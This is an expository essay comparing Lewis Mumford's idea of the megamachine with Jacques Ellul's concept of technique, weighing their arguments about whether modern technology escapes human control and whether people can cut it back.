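# Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul on Autonomous Technology

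## What Mumford meant by the megamachine and Ellul by technique

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American historian, and Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian, both argued that modern technology had escaped human control. The idea that technology follows its own course, whatever people decide, is called autonomous technology. Much of the disagreement between the two men starts with what they meant by "technology". Mumford warned of the megamachine, a centrally commanded organisation that uses people as standardised, replaceable parts. Ellul warned of technique, the totality of rational methods aimed at efficiency, of which machines are only a part.

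Mumford had planned to become an electrical engineer, and he published his first articles in *Modern Electrics* in 1911. According to the jacket of *The Myth of the Machine*, a 1931 magazine piece, "The Drama of the Machines", led to a Columbia University extension course on the machine age, which in turn led to *Technics and Civilization* (1934). He used "technics" to mean tools and machines together with the skills, habits and institutions that go with them. The megamachine belongs to his later work on the subject, which includes the essay "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics" (1964) and the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970).

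Ellul spent his career in Bordeaux, where he taught the history of law and institutions and wrote both theology and sociology. *La Technique* came out in 1954. A revised English edition, *The Technological Society*, followed in 1964, and EBSCO credits it partly to the efforts of Robert Hutchins. A sequel, *The Technological System*, appeared in French in 1977 and in English in 1980. Its translator usually writes "technology" where the French has *technique*, although Ellul (1980) calls that substitution a grave error in the book itself and defines technology as the study of technique.

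When Ellul criticised Mumford in 1954, he was responding to Mumford's views of 1934. Mumford's idea of the megamachine did not reach print until a decade after Ellul's criticism. By the early 1960s the two had some of the same American readers. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a week-long conference on technology in Santa Barbara in March 1962, whose papers filled a special issue of the journal *Technology and Culture*. Ellul wrote one of those papers, and Mumford's 1964 essay came out in the same journal.

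### A machine made of people

In his 1966 essay *The First Megamachine*, Mumford explains the idea with the example of the Great Pyramid at Giza. The pyramid is 755 feet square at the base and rose to 481 feet. Its sides differ in length by less than eight inches, and a single slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. The builders had ramps, levers, sledges and copper chisels. Mumford argues that precision on that scale requires a machine, and since the site had almost no machinery, the workforce must have been the machine. Archaeologists missed it because all its parts were human and it left no remains of its own once people stopped obeying.

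Mumford gives the size of the pyramid-building machine as a hundred thousand manpower, or roughly 10,000 horsepower at a tenth of a horsepower per man. He estimates that four or five million people lived in the Nile valley, so this was one person in every forty or fifty. The figure of 100,000 goes back to the Greek historian Herodotus, who wrote some two thousand years after the pyramid was built. Archaeologists who have since excavated the workers' town at Giza put the workforce closer to 20,000, which would reduce the machine to about 2,000 horsepower. The lower figure doesn't affect Mumford's definition, which depends on how the parts fitted together.

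Labourers drafted from the farms every quarter worked at the bottom, beside specialised craftsmen. Each had a narrow task and gave up any initiative while he served. Some wrote the names of their gangs, such as "Boat Gang" and "Vigorous Gang", in red ochre on the blocks of another pyramid. The scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses above them, whom Mumford calls the transmission gear, carried the king's orders down to them. Such a bureaucracy originates nothing and serves only to pass commands along unaltered.

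Orders on this scale also needed records. Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, observes that the earliest writing kept account of grain, cattle and pottery in the temple stores, and that written orders let a ruler assign blame when someone failed to carry them out. Priests supplied the calendar and the astronomy, and kept them secret. Belief that the king was a god or a god's agent held the machine together. Mumford says armed men were essential, but force alone would not have been enough. When belief in the king failed, through defeat, scepticism or open revolt, the machine collapsed.

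Mumford insists that he is using the word "machine" literally. He borrows a definition from the German engineer Franz Reuleaux, for whom a machine was roughly a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that transmits motion and does work under human control. A pyramid gang fits this definition if "resistant" can describe people. That is a large assumption, because a steel shaft resists by keeping its shape, while a labourer may resist by refusing to work. Mumford knew this, and in his 1964 essay he names the system's dependence on "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms" as its most serious weakness. The pyramid army was therefore a machine only to the extent that coercion and belief could make people behave like parts.

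### The modern version

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) argues that Western nations brought the old system back just as they were overthrowing their absolute kings. It returned through the drilled and uniformed army and through factory discipline, and later acquired a scientific ideology and enormous supplies of energy. He calls the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of the present age. He adds that automation has removed much of the system's old dependence on human "servomechanisms" who might refuse to obey.

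In *The Pentagon of Power*, the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) matches the parts of the modern megamachine to those of the original. He sees the wartime American president as the new king and the "secret enclave of scientists" as the new priesthood, with a swollen bureaucracy, army and industry around them. Conscription corresponds to the forced levy, and reactors, rockets, superhighways and underground control centres correspond to the pyramids. He claims that no component of the modern megamachine was missing from the original "in fact or in dream".

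Mumford himself states two differences that complicate the match. Rewards, or what look like rewards, have partly replaced the whip, and there is no longer a Pharaoh. In the 1964 essay the centre of authority "now lies in the system itself", and even the managers and scientists who run it are caught in it. Such a system is much closer to Ellul's account than an organisation in which every order comes from one man.

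By this point Mumford has stretched the concept from a work gang whose every part was a person to a whole military and industrial state full of actual machines. He defends this by arguing that automated factories merely hide the people they still depend on, which is a fair but limited point. But one of the features he uses to identify both megamachines, mass organisation that can do what small groups cannot, is also true of a railway or a public hospital service. Megamachines must therefore be distinguished by their narrower features: central command, standardised human parts, and a shared conviction that the system is irresistible and, so long as nobody opposes it, beneficial. Mumford calls this conviction the myth of the machine.

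### Technique without machines

In the Note to the Reader that opens *The Technological Society*, Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. He adds that present-day technique has no common measure with that of the past.

Ellul's first chapter distinguishes the technical operation from the technical phenomenon. A technical operation is any work done by a certain method to reach a result, and people have always performed such operations, flint-knapping among them. The technical phenomenon appears when people reason consciously about the operation, compare the available methods and look for the one best means. Once they do this everywhere, technique covers economic life, the organisation of states and firms, and the handling of human beings, for example through advertising,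 medicine or schooling. Ellul grants that technique began with the machine and that the machine remains its purest example, but he holds that technique has since become almost independent of it.

Ellul also argues that the machines of the early nineteenth century arrived in a society that had no place for them, and that the result was slums and ruined trades. Technique "integrates the machine into society", meaning that methods of planning, transport, finance and administration rebuilt the machine's surroundings to suit it. He therefore attributes most of the change to these methods rather than to the machines, which reverses the expected order of influence.

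In the sequel, Ellul admits that his early work used "technique" as a concept without explaining it, which caused endless misunderstanding. He remarks that nobody has ever seen "the dog", yet people who know spaniels and boxers understand one another when they use the word, and "technique" in the singular works the same way. He then explains how the word came to cover more than machinery. Observers noticed that the various techniques had efficiency in common, and efficiency doesn't require a machine. His example is speed reading, and there are also techniques of sport and administration. Elwell (2026) recently restated the concept in *Technique and Control*, applying the term to physical technologies, organisational practices and mindsets.

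### The quarrel over energy

In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford divided the past thousand years into three overlapping phases in the development of "the machine and the machine civilization". Each phase has its characteristic power source and materials: water and wood in the eotechnic, coal and iron in the paleotechnic, and electricity and alloys in the neotechnic.

In *The Technological Society* Ellul calls this division of history by energy source "preposterous" because it confuses technique with machines. In his view, the late eighteenth century transformed law, administration, policing and warfare as well as the cotton mill, and a new fuel does not explain a new legal code. He makes a better argument in *The Technological System*. He lists the usual industrial revolutions (coal, electricity, perhaps atomic power) and points out that the next item, the computer, is not a source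 of power. It organises, stores information and prepares decisions, so it does not fit a scheme based on energy sources.

This is a strong criticism of the three phases, but it is only half fair as a reading of the 1934 book. Mumford said there that by "the machine" he meant the entire technological complex, including skills and knowledge, and he began his history with monastery timekeeping, well before coal.

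The charge mostly fails against the later Mumford. His megamachine at first used no new mechanical aids. It consisted of orders, records, training and belief, which Ellul would class as techniques of organisation. Mumford (1966) also opens *The Myth of the Machine* by saying that Karl Marx was wrong to give the material instruments of production "the central place and directive function" in human development.

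The charge still partly holds. Mumford rates the pyramid army in horsepower and explains an organisation by showing that it meets an engineer's definition of a machine. Ellul's speed reader, alone with a book and a stopwatch, doesn't fit that model. But Ellul also compares organisations to machines when it suits him. His ideal bureaucracy runs like an engine, with every office a component and every individual a part.

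### What Ellul made of the megamachine

Ellul discusses the megamachine in the introduction to *The Technological System*. He describes it as an organisation built on total coordination and a continuous growth of order, predictability and above all control. The first cases he gives, Egypt and Mesopotamia, are Mumford's, as is the word itself. In the modern form Ellul describes, a national computer gathers the scattered facts about each person, and neighbours and public opinion can then control people alongside the authorities.

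Ellul then rejects the megamachine as an account of any real society. He writes that it is an illusion to think Babylonian or Aztec society was a mechanism. One might describe the institutions that way, but life within and below them was entirely different. He argues that modern society is not a machine either. It is full of short circuits, jams, chaos and large areas that technique has not reached, and its people have not turned into gears. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier on how much personal relations matter in even the most rigid bureaucracy.

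From this he draws the main distinction of the book, between the technological system and the technological society. The system is rigorous, but it exists within society as a graft, drawing on it and reshaping parts of it without turning the whole into a machine. He thinks some people would like to mechanize all of society. His example is a 1972 plan from the Japan Computer Usage Development Institute, which would have started with an experimental town of 100,000, automated its hospitals, schools, offices and courts, and linked them all by computer, so that decisions would follow automatically from the connections. He says this would come close to the megamachine, and that the intention existed despite financial and methodological obstacles.

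This objection has rather little force against Mumford's account of the ancient world. In the 1966 essay he confines royal control to great collective enterprises, because no bureaucracy could govern a thousand little workshops, each with its own traditions and pride. In the 1964 essay, farming villages resist absorption, and even Rome leaves them a good deal of local autonomy. Like Ellul, then, he describes a machine inside a society that is mostly not a machine. The objection has more force against his account of the modern world. There he writes of a system that threatens to wipe out every residual autonomy, and Ellul's short circuits and voids are evidence that it had not got very far. But Mumford called his picture a warning rather than a prediction, so the two may disagree less than Ellul's tone suggests.

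### A gang, a file and a workshop

The definitions separate more clearly when both have to deal with the same case.

Mumford's model case of the megamachine is the gang that built the pyramids. For Ellul, their work is a technical operation, possibly a brilliant one, but it hardly counts as technique in his full sense. Somebody certainly calculated how to level the bed and move the stone, but as far as the evidence goes, nobody asked whether a tomb was an efficient use of the national labour force. Mumford calls it the most sterile use imaginable. The goal was religious, and was therefore exempt from the comparison of means that Ellul's definition requires.

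A modern police file system gives the opposite result. It collects names, addresses, fingerprints and past offences so that an officer in one town can find out what the police in another town know about a stranger. For Ellul this is entirely technique, and it already was when the files were cards in a drawer; the computer only makes the method faster. He liked the example because a police force that aims at full efficiency ends up needing to know about everybody, including the innocent. Mumford would recognise the scribes and their registers, but a register by itself only passes information and orders along. Whether it belongs to a megamachine depends on who gives the orders and whether the people who receive them may refuse.

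A joiner's shop with a bandsaw, a planer and an electric sander has more machinery than either of the other cases, but Mumford would not object to it. In the 1964 essay he counts small-scale production as democratic technics "even when employing machines", so long as the craftsman stays in active charge of the work. This is probably the best evidence that the later Mumford no longer confused the danger with the equipment.

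Ellul's answer would be less comfortable. It would depend on why the joiner cuts a joint as he does, and whether he could keep cutting it the slow way once the shop across the road had stopped, not on whether he has a bandsaw. If price and delivery times settle the matter, the method has been chosen for him, and he controls only a detail by controlling the saw. Because Ellul looks at what decides between one method and another, while Mumford looks at who is in charge in the workshop, Ellul can reach a gloomy answer even where the joiner is his own master. The weakness of Ellul's approach is that his question is hard to settle from outside, since a joiner who keeps the old joint out of stubbornness looks exactly like one who keeps it because customers pay extra for it.

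### Why the starting dates matter

Mumford dates the megamachine to around the fourth millennium BC. Ellul dates the technical phenomenon, as a force that reshapes a whole society, to the eighteenth century, when several conditions came together: inventions accumulated over a long period, a growing population, a favourable economy, weakened ties to old social groups and customs, and a clear intention to apply technique to everything. He knew that older societies had techniques, but he thought custom and religion had kept them local and limited.

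Because Mumford dates the megamachine to the ancient kingdoms, he cannot attribute its origin to engines and electronics. He says the compulsions behind it are older than the wheel. In his account, it grew out of kingship, war and the wish for unlimited power, and modern equipment has only provided better means of pursuing an old ambition. Ellul objects that if the ancient kingdoms were already megamachines, then the cause of a mechanised society "is not to be sought in the technological growth of our civilization". He believed that the technological system was exactly what could bring such a society about.

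The dates also affect whether past collapses show that escape is possible. The Egyptian megamachine broke down after the age of the great pyramids, in a revolt so thorough that it took centuries to reunite the country, and similar systems lapsed for long periods elsewhere. Mumford would see these as failures of the same thing that exists today, and so as evidence that it can fail again. Ellul could accept that every one of these collapses happened and still learn nothing from them about the present, because he would see ancient Egypt as a monarchy with some impressive methods, from a time before technique in his sense had begun.

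## Ellul's argument that technique grows and governs itself

Ellul devotes the second chapter of *The Technological Society* to arguing that nobody steers modern technique. His argument has four main premises: people adopt the most efficient method automatically, each technique gives rise to more, all techniques form one whole, and no outside authority directs that whole. He still held all four in 1977, when he gave each a chapter of *The Technological System* and used "unity" for what the translation of the earlier book calls monism. He criticizes Mumford in passing, usually because he thinks Mumford has missed one of the premises.

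### Automatism of technical choice

Ellul thinks nobody really chooses between two methods once someone has measured their results and found one better, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. He calls this the automatism of technical choice. Similarly, when surgeons learn to perform an operation that used to be impossible, they don't choose it; it is simply there. In his view, the person who seems to decide only registers the result, which a machine could do as well.

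The comparison works only if there is a single scale. A hospital can try to treat the most patients in a day, lose the fewest, or spend the least on each, and the best method for one aim may be a poor one for another. Ellul saw this difficulty and discussed industries that concentrated production in huge plants and then began to break them up. In his view, they did so because they had found the big plants less efficient from another point of view, not because they had changed their minds about how people ought to work. But somebody had to choose that other point of view, and they could not make the choice by measurement.

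Ellul's better argument is a dilemma. Someone who wants to keep his freedom of choice can stick to traditional, moral or personal methods, but he loses to competitors who use technical ones. If he adopts technical methods himself, he wins but gives up the freedom he wanted to protect. Ellul's bleakest example is propaganda. He cites Serge Tchakotin, a Russian biologist who ran campaigns against the Nazis in Germany, and concludes that culture, religion and education are useless against propaganda and only more propaganda works. A milder example is Lenin, who in Ellul's account turned politics from an art into a method, so that even a mediocre politician who followed it could get decent results.

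The dilemma is real in war and business, and it explains how a method can spread among people who all dislike it. But it arises only when a rival is free to use the method. Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847 shortened the working day of women and young people in textile mills. An owner who obeyed it didn't lose out to other British mills, because they had to obey it too. Foreign mills did not, so owners still faced the dilemma when competing with them. Whether people can escape it depends on how many of their competitors they can bring under the same rule.

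### Self-augmentation

The second premise is that technique now progresses almost without decisive human intervention. Ellul argues that people in every trade still look for improvements, and the small ones accumulate until almost anyone who tackled the next big problem would solve it. The telephone fits this account, since lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for one at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. The telephone therefore didn't depend on Bell, but it still needed inventors, backers and a patent office, and people can intervene at any of those points.

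Ellul states two laws of this growth:

1. Within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible.
2. It tends to grow geometrically, by multiplication rather than addition.

Ellul illustrates the process with a machine that grinds up kitchen waste and washes it down the sink. The waste ends up in rivers that supply drinking water. Bacteria can break it down, but they need a great deal of oxygen, so engineers must find a way to add oxygen to the rivers. A technical solution has produced a technical problem, which calls for another technique. Ellul later described this as an absence of feedback, because people repair the effects instead of correcting the cause, and each repair adds to the growth of technique.

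A city could also have banned the grinder, as New York did in most of its districts to protect the sewers, lifting the ban only in 1997. Ellul could point out that the ban ended after a trial showed the sewers could handle the waste, so a technical judgement settled the matter. But the ban had still stopped the chain at its first link for years, and nothing in the chemistry of rivers had prevented the city from imposing it.

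The first law makes an exception for the collapse of an entire society, so techniques lost when Rome fell don't contradict it. Techniques that people abandon while their civilisation survives are a bigger problem for the law. Airlines began supersonic passenger flights by Concorde in 1976 and stopped in 2003, and no airline offered such flights for the next twenty years. Ellul would presumably say that Concorde burned too much fuel and that slower aircraft moved people more efficiently. That's a fair description, but if any technique people give up must have been the less efficient one, no possible event could count against the law.

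For the second law, Ellul reasons that techniques combine, so more techniques allow more combinations. He gives no figures, but an invented example can test this reasoning. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and eleven can form 55, which is far from double. If every combination counts, from a single technique to all of them together, ten techniques give 1,023 and eleven give 2,047. The number of combinations therefore grows geometrically only if every combination counts.

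A possible combination need not be useful, either. It's hard to see, for example, what use anyone would have for a combination of shorthand and bread-baking. The pace of invention depends on how many combinations are useful and how long people take to find them. If a fixed share of the possible pairs yielded a new technique every year, techniques would multiply even faster than the law implies, but if useful pairs grew scarce, growth could level off. Ellul's argument from combinations doesn't show which to expect.

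Ellul criticizes Mumford for thinking that mechanical progress was nearing its end. In *Technics and Civilization*, Mumford (1934) pointed out that the main inventions of the neolithic age had stayed much the same for thousands of years, and he expected the modern world to reach a similar plateau. Ellul calls this a "dangerous confidence". He was right to doubt the forecast, since jet engines, nuclear reactors and electronic computers all arrived within twenty years of Mumford's book.

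Mumford is partly right, since individual machines do reach limits. A good water turbine already turns more than nine-tenths of the energy it receives into useful work, so nobody will ever build one that is twice as efficient. But a limit on turbines does not limit new methods of management or advertising, which Ellul also counts as technique. Mumford's own emphasis changed too, and the coming plateau is not part of the argument in his 1964 essay.

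### Monism

Ellul's third premise is that all techniques form a single whole. He thinks that organising an office and building an aircraft have the same essential features, and that techniques depend on one another so closely that nobody can keep the good ones and throw out the bad. He also thinks that nobody can separate a technique from its use. He says that killing a neighbour with a car is a crime, not a use of the car, because a technique comes with its own rules and people can only follow them or leave it alone. He adds that every technique has unforeseen harmful effects, and that people can't get the benefits without them.

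Techniques depend on one another, as cars depend on refineries, roads and traffic police, but people can sometimes remove one and keep the rest. Governments around the world got rid of leaded petrol and kept the car. Refiners had to change their methods to make this possible, so Ellul could call it one more technical repair, but people had also picked out a bad part and removed it.

Ellul treats Mumford as typical of those who separate a machine from its use. In 1934 Mumford admired the great printing press as a marvel of precision and cooperation, and contrasted it with the vulgar emotions in the newspapers it printed. Ellul replies that the newspaper's contents are technical too, because they are produced by psychological methods that help readers put up with life among machines and distract them from revolt. A high-minded paper would either go unread, leaving the press idle, or eventually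 turn its readers against technical society, including its presses.

Some of this is plausible, since a rotary press is expensive and its owner has to sell a lot of papers to pay for it. But Paris in the 1950s had both the sober *Le Monde* and the sensational *France-Soir*, and both needed fast presses. The press required a large print run but left much of a paper's content and tone open. Ellul might answer that the two papers differed too little to matter, but he would then be judging the quality of newspapers, as Mumford was.

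Ellul makes a similar complaint about Mumford's view of the army. Mumford had written that a purely mechanical system of industry must tend toward the form of an army, and that the army is not ideal. Ellul objects that Mumford limits technique to machines. If drill, supply and command are also techniques, the army is simply the form that efficient organisation takes, and Mumford's distaste for it is irrelevant. By 1964 Mumford counted armies as machines too, but he still thought them far from ideal. He was entitled to, because an organisation can be very good at what it does and still be a bad thing to have.

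Ellul also cites Mumford in support, saying that even a writer so well disposed toward the machine recognises that people tend to use inventions whether they need them or not. Builders put up sheet-iron walls although they knew that iron conducts heat, and anaesthetics led surgeons to perform superfluous operations. But Mumford was describing a tendency, and if an operation was superfluous, the surgeon could have declined to do it, as many later did. American surgeons still had anaesthetics in the 1980s, but they took out tonsils far less often than in the late 1950s, when they did so more than a million times a year. The decline came after doctors began to doubt that most of the children benefited.

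### Autonomy

The fourth premise is that economics, politics and morals do not direct technique. Ellul begins with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management. Taylor treated the factory as a closed organism, leaving questions of what it made and why outside its design. Ellul thinks a police force needs the same independence to be fully efficient, and that whether its methods are legal then matters less than whether they work. In his account, moral judgement applies only to moral problems, so technicians judge technical problems by technical standards alone and are free of the main restraint on people in the past.

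Ellul allows for only two kinds of government intervention in a technical field. Intervention for sentimental or theoretical reasons has a negative effect or none, and intervention for reasons of political technique merely combines two techniques. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, partly because of worries about noise and the upper atmosphere, and this ended the project. If those worries were sentimental, the effect was negative, but a sentiment had also blocked a technique, which Ellul says can't happen. If Congress was practising political technique, so is any government that intervenes successfully, and the claim that technique is independent of politics is compatible with any outcome.

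Ellul thinks individuals have less control over technique than governments do. He compares the human operator to a slug dropped into a slot machine, which starts the mechanism and takes no part in what follows. People get tired and discouraged and make unpredictable choices, so designers try to leave them as little responsibility as possible. Ellul argues that so few people object because technique has driven the sacred out of nature and religion, and people, who can't live without the sacred, have transferred their reverence to technique itself.

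This remark is perceptive, but it weakens the premise. If technique goes unchallenged because people revere it, its independence rests partly on a belief that they can lose. Mumford thought the pyramid builders' machine broke down because people lost their belief in it.

### The atomic bomb

The bomb is a hard case because the technique was so powerful and its sponsor so easy to identify. Ellul argues that atomic research had to produce the bomb before the industrial reactor, because the bomb was the simplest use of atomic energy and the reactor raised all the same problems and more. He also argues that whoever has the bomb is led to use it, because people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available, for good or ill. He quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

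Ellul's claim that the bomb had to come before nuclear power is too strong. The order is wrong for reactors in general. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb came from reactors. The order is right for power stations, which Ellul had in mind, since nobody generated electricity from a reactor until 1951. But difficulty is only one explanation for that delay, and Ellul himself grants that the state's war aims steered the research. If governments had wanted electricity first and spent as much on it as they spent on the bomb, the gap might have been much smaller or the order might have changed.

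Ellul could still appeal to his dilemma. Scientists in the American project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and no government at war could comfortably accept that risk. But I see no way to describe that pressure as the physics developing by itself.

 It came from war and rivalry, and it would have been far weaker in peacetime.

Later events are hard to reconcile with the claim about use. When the English edition appeared in 1964, several states had the bomb, but none had dropped one on an enemy for nineteen years. Ellul could count tests and threats as uses. But states held back in large part because they feared retaliation, so the competition that forces people to use a technique in the dilemma gave them a reason not to use this one.

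### The charge of fatalism

Many critics have called Ellul a fatalist. The New Atlantis concedes that his argument at times "reaches a low register of angsty fatalism", but also finds a message of freedom and hope once his other writings are taken into account. It suggests that the early 1950s, just after a world war and at the start of the atomic age, help explain the doomsaying. The period may well explain the tone, but it doesn't settle whether the argument leaves people any choice. Ellul gave his own answer to that question in a foreword to the 1964 edition.

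Ellul says he is describing a probable course of events. He compares himself to a doctor who gives a prognosis and knows that the patient may surprise him. Three events could upset the forecast: a general war that destroyed technological society, a growing number of people who saw the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and resolved to change course, or an intervention by God. He can't rule these out, but he sees no way to include them in a sociological analysis. He says that if people care only about adapting and getting on, things will go as he has described. For him, freedom means overcoming necessity, and the first act of freedom is to become aware of that necessity. He admits that he doesn't yet know what to do after that.

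This is consistent with chapter 2 for a single person, who can understand the dilemma, refuse the technical method and accept defeat. In the foreword, Ellul says he doesn't deny an inner sphere of freedom, but he does deny that individual acts currently have any influence on social mechanisms.

In the foreword, Ellul leaves room for the second of his three events, in which awareness spreads and people change the course of a whole society, but in chapter 2 he gives reasons to think such a movement could never succeed. He says there that everyone favours technical progress, and that those who resist it with non-technical means lose. If they organise, raise money and run campaigns, they are using technique, and by the terms of the dilemma they have already submitted to it.

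The two fit together only if the laws in chapter 2 are conditional and hold for as long as people put efficiency ahead of everything else. That position is more defensible, and the foreword's many "ifs" suggest that Ellul meant something like it. But it considerably weakens the claim that technique governs itself. A mill owner in 1846 who cared only about output had no real choice about the length of the working day, but Parliament, which also cared about other things, changed it a year later.

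## Mumford's case for human choice and democratic technics

Mumford put his hope in changes of mind like Parliament's. He thought people had built the modern technical system to satisfy certain wishes, so they could cut it back if they came to want something else. He makes this case most concisely in "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics".

Mumford begins that essay with politics. By democracy he means giving final authority to the whole community rather than to any organisation or group within it. Experts and institutions are useful, but they act with the community's permission. He also stresses personal autonomy. People give up part of it when they are ill, and he says that giving it up every day would turn life into a chronic illness. He thinks democracy is easiest to see in small groups whose members know one another, and that a centralised organisation runs most efficiently when the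 people in it have no purposes of their own. His argument therefore already favours small scale before he discusses machines.

### Two kinds of technics

Mumford argues that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Neolithic. Authoritarian technics is large, centralised and organised around the system, and very powerful but unstable. Democratic technics is small-scale production that the craftsman or farmer directs. It could not have built a pyramid, but it was widespread, needed few resources and recovered well from disasters. Mumford says it supported every historic culture, even the most oppressive, and that the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of fifth-century Athens show no trace of coercion.

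The pottery is an awkward example because Athenian workshops used slaves, and one vase-painter of the sixth century BC signed himself as a slave. Mumford claims only that some autonomy survived in the workshop, and a slave may well have decided how to draw a horse. But he decided little else, so a workshop can be small and skilled without being democratic in the sense Mumford defines at the start of the essay.

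The old authoritarian technics had several weaknesses. Farming took about nine-tenths of all labour, and the villages resisted being absorbed into the system. A break anywhere in the chain of command could bring down the whole organisation. The myth of kingship bred paranoia along with obedience. The most serious weakness was that the system's working parts were people, who might disobey. Mumford thinks automation has removed this weakness.

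That step creates a problem for his conclusion. The pyramid builders' machine stopped when people stopped obeying. If the modern system can run without people's obedience, it is hard to see why their refusal would stop it. Mumford's account of why people put up with the system contains an answer, although he doesn't present it as one.

### The magnificent bribe

According to Mumford, the modern system has a hold on people because it has adopted one principle of democracy, that everyone should have a share of the goods. Each person may claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities few people could get before. In return, they must ask for nothing the system doesn't provide and take everything it does, in the amounts that suit the system. Mumford calls this offer a magnificent bribe and says people who accept it have no further choice.

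But a bribe makes sense only if the person's cooperation is worth something. A factory without workers still needs customers, and a government that builds missiles still needs taxpayers. If Mumford is right about the bribe, automation has made the system less dependent on people's labour, but it still depends on their spending and consent. He seems to have noticed this later. In *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* (2018), Loeb quotes a passage from *The Pentagon of Power* in which Mumford names "continence and selectivity" as the two unforgivable sins in a society that runs on the bribe, which suggests that he thought they could damage it.

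Mumford overstates the bribe's condition that anyone who accepts some of the system's goods must accept all of them. An American in 1964 could accept penicillin and do without a television. The condition is more realistic for goods that change everyone's surroundings. Once the shops have moved to the edge of town and the bus has stopped running, a person who would rather not own a car may have to buy one.

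Mumford accepts that the goods are real and that many are admirable. He objects to what people must accept in exchange, including the risk that the system will poison them while feeding them or exterminate them while defending them. He asks whether it is worth giving up a few years at Walden Pond, where Henry David Thoreau lived in a cabin, for a lifetime in Walden Two, the community in B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel where planners condition everyone's behaviour.

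Mumford's question about the conditions attached to abundance assumes a reader who already has it. In November 1970 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that pre-industrial societies had never shown any sign of abolishing famine or early death on a large scale, and that most people alive still lacked the abundance Mumford was worried about. The reviewer wondered how many Indians or Indonesians would be troubled by his warnings about overfeeding. A hungry person has good reason to take the food and ask about the conditions later. Mumford could reply that he wants to keep the goods without the conditions, but then he has to show that people can get them that way.

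### Near Ellul, and away from him

Much of this closely resembles Ellul's argument. Mumford says that authority now lies in the system and that even its managers are trapped. His claim that the system's power tends to increase without limit is close to Ellul's idea of self-augmentation, and his claim that no choice remains after the first one is close to Ellul's monism.

Mumford disagrees with Ellul about why technological systems expand. He blames ancient compulsions, rather than any particular invention, and a way of thinking, which he traces to Francis Bacon and Galileo, that ignores most of the human personality and makes control the chief purpose of life. Ellul thinks a manager expands the system because a rival will beat him if he doesn't, while Mumford thinks the manager is driven by the same irrational urge as a pharaoh. A law or treaty might relieve the competitive pressure Ellul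 describes, but it would not remove the obsession Mumford describes.

The nuclear arms race gives Mumford some support. Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains why the United States wanted enough warheads to deter an attack, but it does much less to explain why the country had about 31,000 in 1967.

Mumford also says he is giving a warning, not a prediction. Loeb recalls that Mumford compared himself to the prophet Jonah and said he would die happy if his tombstone could call him a fool whose fears had never come true. In the Bible, God spares Nineveh because its people hear Jonah's warning and act on it. Ellul's forecast was also conditional, but it was like a doctor's prognosis, which a patient does not have to hear in order to recover.

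Swer (2004) argues in *Technics and (para)praxis* that Mumford was a technological voluntarist, who believed that the human mind creates technology and can come to control it. Some critics have instead read him as a technological determinist, someone who thinks technology fixes the shape of society. Swer traces Mumford's voluntarism to psychoanalysis. Mumford combined Sigmund Freud's model of the mind with an idea of his own, the idolum, the shared world of symbols through which a society sees its surroundings. People build tools and cities to match their idolum, and living with those tools and cities then reinforces it. The modern idolum presents nature and people as mechanisms. Swer thinks that if people replaced it, the megamachine could no longer function.

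Annie Gouilleux, who translated Mumford into French, discusses his view of technology in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Entretien avec Lewis Mumford sur Le Mythe de la Machine* (2019). She says that Mumford, unlike Ellul, refused to see the machine as a force independent of human will, and that people must be able to unmake what they have made.

Swer makes a good case that Mumford believed in human control, but the fact that technology began in human minds isn't enough to support that belief, because people can start things they can't stop. The idolum makes the problem harder, because it shapes the wishes of the people who are supposed to replace it. Mumford looked to history for a solution. Swer describes his historical books as a psychoanalysis of whole societies, meant to bring old traumas to light and remind readers of better ways to live. This might well work on a reader, but it is less clear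 how it would work on a society, since most of its members will never read the books.

### Cutting the system back

Mumford's general remedy is to cut the system back until it leaves room for human alternatives and for purposes beyond the system itself. He would give up quantity for choice, favour variety over standardisation, and move authority from the organisation to the person and the self-governing group. He thought this could redeem large areas of technology, and he hoped to avoid anything as drastic as the destruction of machines in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

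Mumford took a slogan from the astronaut John Glenn, whose automatic controls malfunctioned in orbit in 1962. Glenn steered the capsule himself and, according to Mumford, said "Now let man take over!" as he climbed out. The example only partly suits Mumford's case, because Glenn controlled which way the capsule pointed, but other people had decided almost everything else about the flight, including whether it should happen. It does count against Ellul's comparison of the human operator to a slug in a slot machine, since a slug could not have taken over the steering. Mumford later applied the same rule to computers. Loeb reports that he thought people could use them productively if they kept their heads and reserved the final decision for themselves.

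Mumford also wanted people to spend the free time that machines had given them on skilled work that mass production can't do, or can't do profitably. He admired the slogan of the do-it-yourself movement but admitted that the movement had got bogged down in selling people more machines. Ellul would have expected this. Someone who wants to make a table without relying on a factory soon buys a factory-made drill and sander. But Mumford didn't object to craftsmen using machines, so buying them doesn't by itself defeat his purpose. Because an amateur earns his living some other way, he doesn't need to sell the table and can cut the joints as slowly as he likes, which a joiner with competitors may not be able to do.

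Mumford's claim about childbirth is harder to judge. He thought the emphasis was already moving from an officious, "often lethal" hospital routine to a more human procedure that gave the initiative back to the mother. "Often lethal" was out of date. Maternal deaths in the United States fell from more than 600 per 100,000 births in 1930 to fewer than 40 in 1960, while birth moved from the home to the hospital. He was partly right about the routine. American doctors made a surgical cut to widen the birth canal in about six out of ten vaginal births in 1979, but in only about one in eight by 2012, after trials had found that routine cutting did more harm than good. Caesarean sections, however, rose from under 5 per cent of births in 1965 to about a third.

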